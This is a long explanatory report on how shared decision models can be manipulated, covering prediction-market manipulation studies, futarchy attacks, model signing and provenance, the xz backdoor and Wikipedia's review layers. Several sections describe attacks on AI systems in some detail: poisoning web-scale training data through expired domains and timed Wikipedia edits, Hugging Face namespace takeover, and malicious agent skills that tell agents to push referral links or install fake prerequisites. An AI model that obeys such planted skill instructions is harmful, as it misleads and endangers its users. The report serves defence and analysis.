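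Early laboratory results supported the theory. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price, so they had reason to push it up. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the manipulation failed because the other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could not trade and had to guess an asset's value from the market. The manipulators' bonus depended on how many observers guessed a chosen value. They tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

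For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at real racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The odds moved visibly, but other people's betting hardly changed overall. Some bettors seemed to treat the large bet as information and others did not, and the two reactions roughly offset each other.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) has the longest record and covers three American election markets. On the afternoon of 15 October 2004, a single trader drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election on the TradeSports exchange from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An attack a month earlier lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped.

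Rhode and Strumpf found 46 newspaper accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944. Prices typically returned to near their earlier level within days. After alleged Democratic manipulation, however, the combined figures for presidential, state and city races were still above the previous week's range five days later. Rhode and Strumpf take this as a sign that manipulation lasted longer in local races, which is relevant to repositories because much of their content is also local.

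During the 2000 presidential campaign, an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, used eleven trades in randomly chosen directions, worth $3,116 in total, or about 2% of all trading. The trades raised the return on the targeted contracts by 4% in the first half hour. Half of that increase disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

A manipulator can succeed even if the price quickly reverses. The trader behind the October 2004 attack used about $20,000, and lost a little over a tenth of it if they bought the shares back at once. The attack got coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

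### 817 markets, sixty days later

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold from December 2023. They assigned 817 markets at random to three groups. In one group they bought yes shares until the price rose by 5 points, in another they bought no shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. Right after the trades, the average price in the yes group was 10 points above that in the no group, after adjusting for differences in starting prices.

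| Time since the trades | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Traders pushed prices back, mostly in the first week, but never all the way. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already closed, whose prices a past trade could no longer affect. In the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

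If prices in the flood market behaved the same way, a manipulator could push the price from 12% down to 10% and expect it to be about 10.9% two months later, still below the break-even point. Under the earlier assumptions, the expected loss would be 3.4 units.

Manifold's currency at the time could buy charitable donations but not dollars, so traders may have had too little incentive to correct the prices. When the site briefly offered markets in a currency redeemable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 of them, pushing prices by 4 points. The initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days. The gap may have narrowed faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. Each push cost $15.72 on average.

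Traders reversed more of the manipulation in some markets than in others. Within a week, they undid 51% of the price change in markets where somebody had traded in the day before the manipulation, compared with 19% in the rest. They undid 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the others. They undid 47% when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% when it did not, although this difference was only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so something else about the busier markets might explain the larger reversals.

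Their mathematical model offers a reason. It assumes that traders have limited money, dislike risk and may learn from the price. In simulations where traders ignored the price when forming their beliefs, the market reversed 40% of the manipulated price change in the long run with 11 traders, and 82% with 61. When traders took the price as their own belief, the market reversed none of the change, because everyone thought the manipulated price was right. An independent estimate, such as one on Metaculus, gives traders another basis for their beliefs.

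### Why the findings differ

The older studies mostly covered prominent contests. Traders betting on Bush in October 2004 could read a dozen polls, and racetrack bettors see similar races every week, so both groups had firm views about the right price. Manifold's markets averaged 27 traders, and many covered subjects with no other forecast. Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so their main result applies to thin markets. They suspect that the effects of expensive manipulation in very large markets might last longer, since few traders could afford to undo it, but nobody has tested this.

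The size of the push also matters. A drop from 54 to 10 in three minutes is an obvious opportunity to buy, whereas a move from 50% to 55% looks like an ordinary change of opinion. Camerer's experiment cancelled the bets, so it tested whether other people would follow a false signal but couldn't show whether they would correct one that stayed in place. The Iowa experiment consisted of only eleven trades on a single election, so it had little chance of distinguishing a small lasting effect from ordinary price movements. Rasooly and Rozzi could detect such an effect because they compared hundreds of markets.

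The Manifold result doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea. Traders had no warning that someone was making random purchases, so the prospect of profiting from a manipulator could not have attracted anyone to the market. But a real manipulator would also give no warning, at least the first time.

In laboratory experiments, whether manipulation worked depended on what the manipulator stood to lose. In the early experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses, and each could leave the others to make the losing trades. Deck and colleagues removed both restraints. Their manipulators had plenty of money, knew the asset's true value and earned nothing from trading, only from the amounts that forecasters invested in the wrong outcome. Under those conditions, prices stopped being informative and misled the forecasters. The experiment had only one session for each version of the market and deliberately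 favoured the manipulators, so it shows that manipulation can succeed but not how often it does. Its conditions still resemble the road contractor's fairly well, because the contractor's trading losses are trivial compared with the value of the contract.

Deck and colleagues also found that the manipulators mainly distorted completed trades, while unfilled offers to buy or sell remained informative. A model that imports a market price could therefore check those offers before accepting the latest trade price.

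### When the price makes the decision

Some organisations use market prices to choose between actions. This gives traders a reason to mislead even if they don't care what the organisation does.

Suppose the town will build either the barrier or a pumping station, whichever has the better chance of keeping the streets dry. It opens a market on each and cancels all trades on the option it rejects, because nobody will learn how that option would have performed. Traders earn the amount by which they improve the market's Brier score. A trader who moves a price from p to the true probability t improves the score by an expected (t − p)².

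The barrier is priced at 60% and the pumps at 30%. The last trader to act knows that the true figures are 70% and 65%. If the trader corrects both prices, the town builds the barrier and the trader earns (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01. If the trader corrects only the pumps' price, the town builds the pumps, because 65% is higher than 60%, and the trader earns (0.65 − 0.30)² = 0.1225, about twelve times as much. The town then gets the worse option, even though the one price the trader changed is now correct.

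Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in markets where the decision maker always picks the option with the best price. Chen and co-authors showed that a decision maker can restore honest incentives by choosing partly at random, giving every option some chance, and dividing each payment by the probability of the option chosen. If the town follows the prices nine times out of ten, it pays the usual amount divided by 0.9 when it builds the favourite and divided by 0.1 when it builds the other. The expected reward is then 0.01 for correcting the barrier price and 0.1225 for correcting the pump price, whichever is the favourite, so the trader gains nothing by steering the choice. The drawback is that the town must knowingly build what looks like the worse option one time in ten. The method also doesn't deter a pump manufacturer, whose reward comes from outside the market.

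Repositories that score decision models have the same gap. If a contributor understates the value of the barrier and the town believes the estimate, the town never builds the barrier, so nobody can score the estimate.

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, decides proposals through two markets, one on the value of an organisation's token if the proposal passes and one on its value if the proposal fails. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains that the decision depends on the average prices over the voting period and a set margin, 3% in its example. Because prices are averaged, a brief spike has little effect, so an attacker has to hold the price up while others have time to respond.

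Ben Hawkins of the Solana Foundation proposed buying $50,000 of MetaDAO's token from its treasury below the market price. According to MetaDAO's founder, as reported in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Hawkins spent $250,000 in the pass market to make the proposal look valuable, but other traders took the opposite side and the proposal failed. In Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?*, the founder links the attempt to a common suspicion that such markets are just voting by rich people.

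The case is encouraging, although the founder has an interest in telling it. The traders on the other side had a direct reason to act, because selling tokens cheaply would have hurt every holder. The attacker also gets the $250,000 back and can try again, because a failed proposal cancels the trades in its pass market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several other ways for a proposer to raise the pass price above the fail price without creating matching value. It concludes that these markets need human reviewers and can't yet be both open to everyone and fully automatic.

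### Recent price moves and the news

Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the race for governor of California early in 2026. An account called Fine-Tributary then spent more than $44,000 on contracts for a Mahan victory on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange, and the price rose to 96%. Mahan was polling at about 4%. Vote share and probability of winning are different measures, but a 96% chance was implausible for a candidate so far behind. Other traders brought the price down, but by then the *New York Post* and the *California Post* had reported a surge of support, according to an article in the Thai business daily bangkokbiznews (2026) on how little money traders need to make a candidate look like the favourite. The trader's motive is unknown.

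Smaller sums might be enough to move the odds in markets with less trading. CNN discussed the odds for the next Speaker of the House using a market on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, where people had traded only $16,000 in total. Bangkokbiznews reports that a few hundred dollars could have moved those odds by 10 points, judging by the offers in markets of similar size. Kalshi responds to such concerns with the economists' argument that traders who profit from the correct outcome keep manipulation in check, according to ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026). That argument is more convincing for a presidential election market than for one as small as the Speaker market.

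Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with press articles to measure how often price moves reach the news. They found 44,976 moves of at least 5 points that came with heavy one-sided trading. In the days after such a move, articles cited the market's odds about 33% more often than usual. The same piece of news could have caused both the trading and the articles, and Ibrahim and Zaki didn't try to identify which moves were manipulation.

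They then divided the typical cost of a 5-point move by the share of moves that the press cited within a week, which gives the expected cost per cited move. If a move costs $10,000 and one in a hundred is cited, that figure is $1 million, the same as if a move costs $100,000 and one in ten is cited. The result was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because the press rarely cited moves in the cheaper ones. Fine-Tributary paid far less, but the list of famous cases omits attempts that nobody reported.

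An attacker on a repository does not face this trade-off. If forty towns automatically import a flood estimate, they receive every change to it, even if the river is obscure.

Reports of cheating on these exchanges often mix manipulation with insider trading. An insider, such as a campaign worker who bets on unpublished polling, takes money from other traders unfairly but usually moves the price towards the truth. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) covers both kinds of offence, so its total isn't a count of manipulation. In the article, Polymarket's head of investigations describes a warning sign that would also be useful to a repository, a burst of trades from several new accounts that share the same device.

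Manipulators can also use false information instead of false trades. A fake poll that circulated in August 2026 raised that concern, although Allyn (2026), in *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, reports that it may not have been an attempt to rig a market. Traders can also interfere with the event or record that settles a bet, as *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found in very short-term contracts on asset prices.

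### A repository without stakes

In a repository, an attacker can normally change 12% to 11% with no expense beyond the effort of getting the edit accepted, and whoever changes it back earns nothing. The optimistic results about prediction markets therefore don't apply to repositories, because they all depend on people who make money by being right. The simulation in which traders adopted the price as their own belief is closer to the repository case, because towns import a flood estimate when they have no view of their own.

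Each town has something at stake, but too little to act alone. A wrong decision costs a town 160,000. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that someone has corrupted the figure enough to reverse its decision, a perfect check is worth at most 3,200 to it, which would not fund much hydrological work. The same check is worth up to 1.6 million to 500 identical towns together. Each town would prefer that another paid, so the repository has to collect the money or find a sponsor. Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest spending it on a second estimate from an independent source, or on keeping several informed people active on each important model.

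Warning every user that the figures may be corrupt takes less effort, but it can backfire. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on market prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated the market. Warnings should therefore name the models in doubt.

A repository could also create stakes by asking contributors for a deposit that they would lose if a reviewer caught them cheating. Suppose the road contractor would gain 200,000 from a successful edit and nothing from one that reviewers catch before the vote. If reviewers catch half of such edits, the deposit has to exceed 200,000 to make cheating unprofitable, and no honest hydrologist would put up that much to share a flood estimate. If they catch 90%, a deposit of about 22,000 is enough, and at 99%, about 2,000 is.

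## Checking where a model came from and whether the copy is intact

Suppose a town pays for a careful review of a model that uses a hydrologist's 12% estimate of flood probability. If someone swaps the file after the review, the town can still receive a copy that uses 11%. A provenance check guards against this. It establishes who published the model, whether the town's copy is the one they published, and what they made it from, but it can't establish that the flood probability is right.

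### Identifying the publisher

Many programs fetch a model by name alone, and someone else can take over that name. On Hugging Face, a large public host of AI models, a model's name consists of its author's account name and a title. If the author deletes the account, anyone can re-register the account name and upload a different model under the old title. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed still listed in the catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, they took over an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing their own code, and gained access to the system that ran it. Google now scans for such models daily and blocks their deployment.

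A change of owner is harder to notice. When an author transfers a model, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so nobody has to update their software. If the author then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops working and the same requests fetch the stranger's model without showing users an error.

Attackers can also open new accounts. ClawHub, the agent-skill registry, let any GitHub account more than a week old publish, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), an early audit of 2,857 skills, found 341 malicious ones, and *SkillSieve* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign. A later count by the security company Antiy, *ClawHavoc*, found at least 1,184. VPNCentral reports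 that 12 accounts were responsible and that one of them uploaded 677.

The registry removed most of the malicious skills that researchers found. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 listed on 20 April. By mid-July only 23 of them still appeared in the registry's records, all labelled malicious or suspicious. But the three automatic scanners that *After the Party* (2026) compared disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, so whether a skill looks safe can depend on which scanner an agent consults.

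A town should therefore confirm the publisher's identity through a source outside the repository. For instance, the hydrologist's university could list the correct account and signing key on its website. Download counts are no substitute, since attackers can inflate them.

### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file, from a ten-line flood model to decades of rainfall records, into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one figure in it from 12% to 11% gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The town can check its copy by computing the file's hash and comparing it with the one the hydrologist published.

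An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash would defeat this check. A digital signature prevents that. The hydrologist has two mathematically linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one given to everyone. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the hash, but only someone with the private key can produce a matching signature.

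Most models consist of several files. Under the model-signing standard of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, the publisher lists every file's hash in a manifest and signs the whole list once. The signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models (OpenSSF, 2025). The town's software first checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the list.

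The manifest needs to include everything that affects the result. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on AI models whose publishers sign the parameters but not the templates and settings. Signing the entire bundle, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack. For the flood model, the bundle should include the description, or someone could relabel a drier river's estimate without invalidating the signature.

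Publishers should also sign models before uploading them. A flaw in Google's Vertex AI software, which the company fixed in April 2026, could have let an attacker swap a model during upload, according to VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw*. A consumer who checked a signature made before the upload would have noticed the swap.

Private keys can leak, and many small contributors have no safe place to keep one. Sigstore, a free signing system, avoids long-lived keys. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, the publisher proves their identity by logging in to an existing account, such as an email account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that expires quickly and records the signature in a public log. An attacker who steals the hydrologist's email account can still sign as the hydrologist, but the hydrologist can search the log for signatures they never made.

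### Who signs, and who checks

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's model-signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped develop the software, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard too.

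Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still had to set up verification of downloaded models by hand. A signature gives no protection unless it is checked, so a repository should make the software that downloads its models check each file and reject any that fail.

Even if everyone checked signatures, they wouldn't detect false content. If the road contractor bribes the hydrologist to publish 11%, the signature on that file is still valid. CoSAI treats every signed statement as a claim by a named party that a file has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it, or that the model has some property, such as a test score. Consumers decide whose claims to accept, and can stop trusting anyone who turns out to have lied. This works well for a test score that others can reproduce, but badly for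 a flood probability that is off by one percentage point, because detecting the error would take about 8,000 independent outcomes.

### The patient contributor: xz, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. For years Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless improvement. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces what followed. In spring 2022, accounts that had no other trace online and were probably fake complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release. In February 2024, after more than two years of useful work, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that let an attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

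A signature check would not have caught the backdoor in xz. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the compromised releases. Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that the Linux distribution had included Jia Tan's public key in its xz package since May 2023, so a check against that key would have accepted the malicious files.

Comparing the xz release with its public source code would have given a clue to the backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the line that activated the backdoor was only in the release files. But releases of this kind routinely contain extra files, and most of the malicious code was in the public source, disguised as test data. Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor by investigating why logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

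A flood model runs just as fast with 11% in it as with 12%, so a repository can't count on a slowdown to reveal tampering. Its maintainers may also be as overstretched as Collin was. Two years of patient work is expensive, but it could be worthwhile for an attacker seeking a billion in road contracts across 500 towns. The best protection is to require a second person's approval before any maintainer, however trusted, can publish a change to an important model. That person must be independent, though, and an attacker could try to fill the role with an account like those that pressed Collin.

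### Tracing the data and the parent models

The engineer's barrier model depends on the hydrologist's estimate, which depends on gauge records. A lineage record lists these dependencies so that a user can trace the model back to its sources. Several formats for these records exist, and a repository could combine them.

| Format | What it could record for the flood model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
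| in-toto statements and SLSA build records | A signed account of which script turned which gauge file into the published model, with the hash of each | Whether the gauge readings were true |
| PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013 | The hydrologist (an "agent") ran an analysis (an "activity") that used the gauge file and produced the 12% (both "entities") | Whether the account is honest, since PROV describes links but does not sign them |
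| AI bill of materials, in a format such as CycloneDX or SPDX | A list of the datasets, parent models and software libraries, with versions | Whether the list is complete, and how the parts fit together |

Lineage can reveal that apparently separate estimates share a source. Suppose five published estimates all put the flood probability at 12%, and the town averages them. If an attacker lowers one independent estimate to 10%, the average falls to 11.6% and the town still builds. If three of the five rely on the same gauge file, corrupting that file could lower all three to 10% and the average to 10.8%, below the break-even point. A town that knew about the shared file could count the three estimates as one.

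People who run language models on their own computers usually download compressed copies, which store each parameter with fewer digits. Third parties often make these copies, and the original publisher's signature doesn't cover them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get an identical file. The original parameters and other inputs were available for 148 of them, but none recorded the full software environment.

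In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the compressed files in the most common format from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details about the software settings and the compression recipe, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly. Better record-keeping would therefore let people check many more of these files. For comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, passed similar rebuild tests.

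When the engineer converts the hydrologist's model for the town's planning software, the result is a new file that the hydrologist never signed. The engineer should publish a signed record with the hash of the original, the conversion script, the software versions and the hash of the result. If the model draws random samples, the record should also include the random generator's starting number, or "seed". Anyone can then rerun the conversion and compare hashes. A match shows that the engineer converted the model faithfully, including any errors already in it.

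### When the content behind a link changes

A lineage record that only links to its data can become inaccurate if the linked data changes, as researchers showed for AI training data in 2023. Large image datasets often list web addresses and captions instead of including the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures from their original sites, but some of those sites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can serve any picture they like.

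Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images. In a private test, they replaced only 1,000 images, which an attacker could have controlled by buying domains for $1,000. A model trained on the altered data misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

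After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets published hashes of their images, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the research first appeared still had no hashes. Two older datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the common download scripts didn't check them.

Strict hash checking also throws away good data. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, which changes the hash. A repository of decision models can avoid this by storing its own copy of the data, since data such as gauge records take up far less space than millions of pictures.

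A stored copy can still capture a bad edit if the attacker knows when the copying will happen. Many AI developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which at the time of the research began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied pages in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given page would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. A false statement added just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from Wikipedia an hour later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's pages this way, without buying any domains, if nobody blocked the account or limited its editing.

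"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" recommended copying Wikipedia pages in random order, so that attackers can't time an edit to land just before a page is copied, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. Of the edits in its data that were eventually reversed, about 50% were undone within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The team reported the weakness to Wikimedia researchers, who acknowledged it. Waiting a day would help less with a repository of flood probabilities, where errors are harder to spot. A repository that publishes a monthly export could instead leave out any change that nobody has reviewed.

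### Pinning a version and reading the changes

Pinning means setting software to use one exact version of a model, identified by its hash, until someone chooses to update it. A town that pins the 12% version is unaffected when an attacker edits the latest one. Pinning also protects users when a stranger takes over an abandoned model name, because the stranger's model has a different hash.

A pin only covers what is inside the file. In 2026 the security research group Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill called money-radar for comparing brokers, banks and other financial services. Each time someone used it, the skill downloaded a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and instructed the agent to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill, so a hash check would still have passed. Most malicious skills stole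 data or installed malware, so this is one of the few documented cases in which an attacker corrupted advice.

Malware can also stay outside the pinned package. Of 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A repository can therefore require a list of each model's imports and outside data, with their hashes, and run the model without internet access so that it can't fetch anything else. If a model needs live data, such as today's river level, the list should include the source and the range of values the model will accept.

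Pinning a model to one version also keeps out later corrections. After the xz attack, Julia programmers discussed returning to xz 5.2.5, the last version without Jia Tan's work. *backdoor in xz-utils and relevance for the Julia ecosystem* shows that this version had a known security flaw, so they had to patch it before pinning it.

A waiting period is a reasonable compromise for changes that aren't urgent. The first compromised xz release appeared 34 days before the public warning. Freund noted that the distributions that included it had mostly done so in pre-release versions, so users of slower-moving versions avoided it. But a delay only helps if someone examines the new version in the meantime.

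Before updating, the town should run the old and new versions with its own costs and compare the recommendations. A change from 12% to 11% would look minor in a list of changed numbers, but the comparison would show that it reverses the recommendation. The comparison would also catch several small changes that reverse the recommendation only in combination. The town should compare each new version with the last one it reviewed, because an attacker could otherwise lower the probability by a tenth of a point at a time. If the recommendation reverses, someone should ask the hydrologist what new evidence justifies the change.

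### Whether contributors should have to prove who they are

Signing ties a model to an account or a key, but not necessarily to a known person. Jia Tan had a consistent name, a key and a long record of good work, and nobody has publicly established who used the name. A repository could also ask for a passport or a confirmed employer, which would make it harder for one person to run many accounts and would give victims someone to sue.

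The fee for such a check would hardly deter an attacker. Suppose each check costs 30. In the earlier example with twenty-five genuine estimates, an attacker needed eight false accounts to reverse the barrier decision. Checks on those accounts would cost 240, while the road contractor stood to gain 200,000. Checking 10,000 honest contributors would cost 300,000. Any deterrent would have to come from the difficulty of finding eight real people willing to lend their names, and from the risk that one of them reveals the scheme.

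The burden is also heavier for some contributors than for others. A volunteer who has kept a river gauge for thirty years may have no institution to vouch for them, and 30 is a lot of money in some of the places that flood most. An engineer at a dam company who knows that its published figures are wrong may be willing to say so only anonymously. Losing such people makes the repository less accurate. Losing volunteers also leaves the remaining maintainers more overworked, which is the weakness Jia Tan exploited.

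Limiting uploads from new accounts takes fewer resources. The 12 accounts in the ClawHub campaign uploaded about 99 skills each, whereas the registry snapshot in *SkillSieve* averaged about three per publisher name. A cap of ten skills in the first month would have slowed the campaign and inconvenienced few honest publishers. Attackers would respond by opening more accounts, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that they already republish the same skill under new names. The operator can block exact copies by hash, but changing one character defeats this check.

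The case for verified identity is strongest where one person's change can reach many towns before anyone else reviews it. A repository could let anyone propose an estimate under a lasting pseudonym and ask for proof of identity only from people who can approve changes to widely imported models. It could keep the proof confidential and pay for the checks. If the flood model has five approvers, the checks would cost 150 in total, and the volunteer with the river gauge could still contribute without showing a passport.

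## Reviewing contributions in public: evidence from Wikipedia and open maps

A valid signature shows a town that the hydrologist published the 11% figure, but someone still has to judge whether the figure is right. Volunteers at Wikipedia and its sister project Wikidata, a database of facts that software can read, have the longest experience of judging strangers' contributions. They usually remove crude vandalism within minutes, but some false content has survived for a decade.

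### The layers of review

Software usually checks an edit first. On English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG scores new edits and reverses those that look most like vandalism. Volunteers called patrollers then read recent edits, often starting with those that software rated as risky. Other editors keep watchlists, which alert them to changes on pages they follow. Administrators can protect a page so that only established editors can change it, and some language editions hold newcomers' edits until a trusted editor approves them. Administrators can also block accounts. A few editors, called checkusers, help them by using the IP addresses behind accounts to detect when one person is running several.

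The software catches more vandalism when its operators accept more mistakes. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, an undated page, says the bot catches about 40% of vandalism when it is allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of good edits, and about 55% when the limit is 0.25%. Suppose 500 edits in 10,000 are vandalism. Under the stricter limit, the bot would remove 200 of them along with about 10 good edits. Under the looser one, it would remove 275 along with about 24 good edits. Even under the stricter limit, nearly 5% of the bot's reverts would be mistakes, because good edits far outnumber bad ones.

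Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* gives preliminary results showing a similar rate on Simple English Wikipedia, where other people undid 6.2% of the local bot's reverts in the last week of January 2026. The rate on Romanian Wikipedia was 1.7%. Wikimedia staff also scored the Simple English edits with a newer tool, using a threshold they had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia. The tool would have reverted more than 500 of 4,508 edits, when people and bots together had reverted 509, so the threshold was probably wrong for that site. A repository should likewise expect to set separate thresholds for floods, crops and hospital admissions.

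Bots mainly shorten the time that bad edits stay up. ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that bad edits stayed up almost twice as long during the outages, although people eventually removed them. A 2009 study in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newsletter, put the median time to correct vandalism at four minutes, but some subtle cases lasted months or years. The 2023 research on Wikipedia snapshots found a similar median.

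Wikidata is closer to a model repository, because programs use its entries without a person reading the page. In 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem on Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones gave that answer to people who asked. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for patrollers to read. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that converts each change into text, scores it with a language model and adds information about the editor. They tested it on human edits from mid-2023. Patrollers using it would have to read 9% of those edits to see 90% of the vandalism. To see 99%, they would have to read 29%, compared with 55% using the current system.

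The classifier learned from edits that people had reverted, so it recognises the kinds of edits people already catch. To check it, an experienced editor judged 1,000 edits from across the range of risk scores and was unsure about 245. Editors may be unsure more often about a flood probability, which is more complex than most Wikidata facts.

Stricter filtering also drives away some newcomers. Halfaker and colleagues (2013) concluded that Wikipedia's quality controls, and the tools that reject contributions automatically, were a key cause of falling retention of new editors. On Wikidata, the current system flags anonymous edits 5.7 times as often as registered users' edits, and the new classifier 4.4 times as often. Part of that gap is justified, since anonymous editors vandalise more. A version that used only the edit's content lowered the ratio to 2.1 but was less accurate.

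### Protecting pages and holding edits

The most common form of protection on English Wikipedia requires an account at least four days old with at least ten edits. A stricter form requires 30 days and 500 edits. Jia Tan, the author of the xz backdoor, could easily have met both requirements.

*Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) compared Wikipedia pages that administrators protected between 2013 and 2022 with similar pages for which they had declined a protection request. Protection helped high-quality articles, which tended to deteriorate without it, and harmed low-quality ones, which tended to improve if left open. It had no notable effect on science and technology articles. Software scored quality from an article's structure and text, so a false number in a well-organised article would not lower the score. Less than 1% of pages are protected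 at any time, but they received 15% of all views in 2022. A repository could similarly protect the few models that many towns import and leave rough new ones open to edits.

Holding Wikipedia edits for approval worked better than critics expected. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 Wikipedia editions that adopted FlaggedRevs, which shows readers the latest approved version of a page while edits from new or anonymous contributors await review. The system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of public view. It may have discouraged some people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most. These results may not carry over to model repositories, because a Wikipedia reviewer can often judge an edit by reading it, and a longer wait could put off more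 people.

Edits to OpenStreetMap, a world map maintained by volunteers, go live as soon as someone saves them, so the project relies on checks after publication. Vandalism has survived in companies' copies of the map after volunteers removed it from the original. Reviewers can compare the shape of a road with aerial photographs, but the photographs don't show its name or speed limit, so it may take someone who knows the street to spot a plausible false value.

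### Failures that lasted for years

From 2012 to 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on Chinese Wikipedia about medieval Russian history and invented much of their content. The articles described a silver mine that never existed and cited nonexistent books or editions. Zhemao claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to feign support. One of Zhemao's articles, on Soviet deportations of Chinese people, passed the review for "featured" status, and other editors translated it into English, Arabic and Russian.

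Patrollers had checked that the articles cited sources and weren't obvious copies, but not whether the obscure sources supported the text. Watchlists didn't help because few people who followed the pages knew the subject. A novelist researching the silver mine uncovered the hoax after noticing that the Russian Wikipedia articles on the same subjects were much shorter or missing. In a flood model, the equivalent of an unsupported citation is an estimate attributed to a real hydrological report that doesn't contain it, which a reviewer would find by opening the report.

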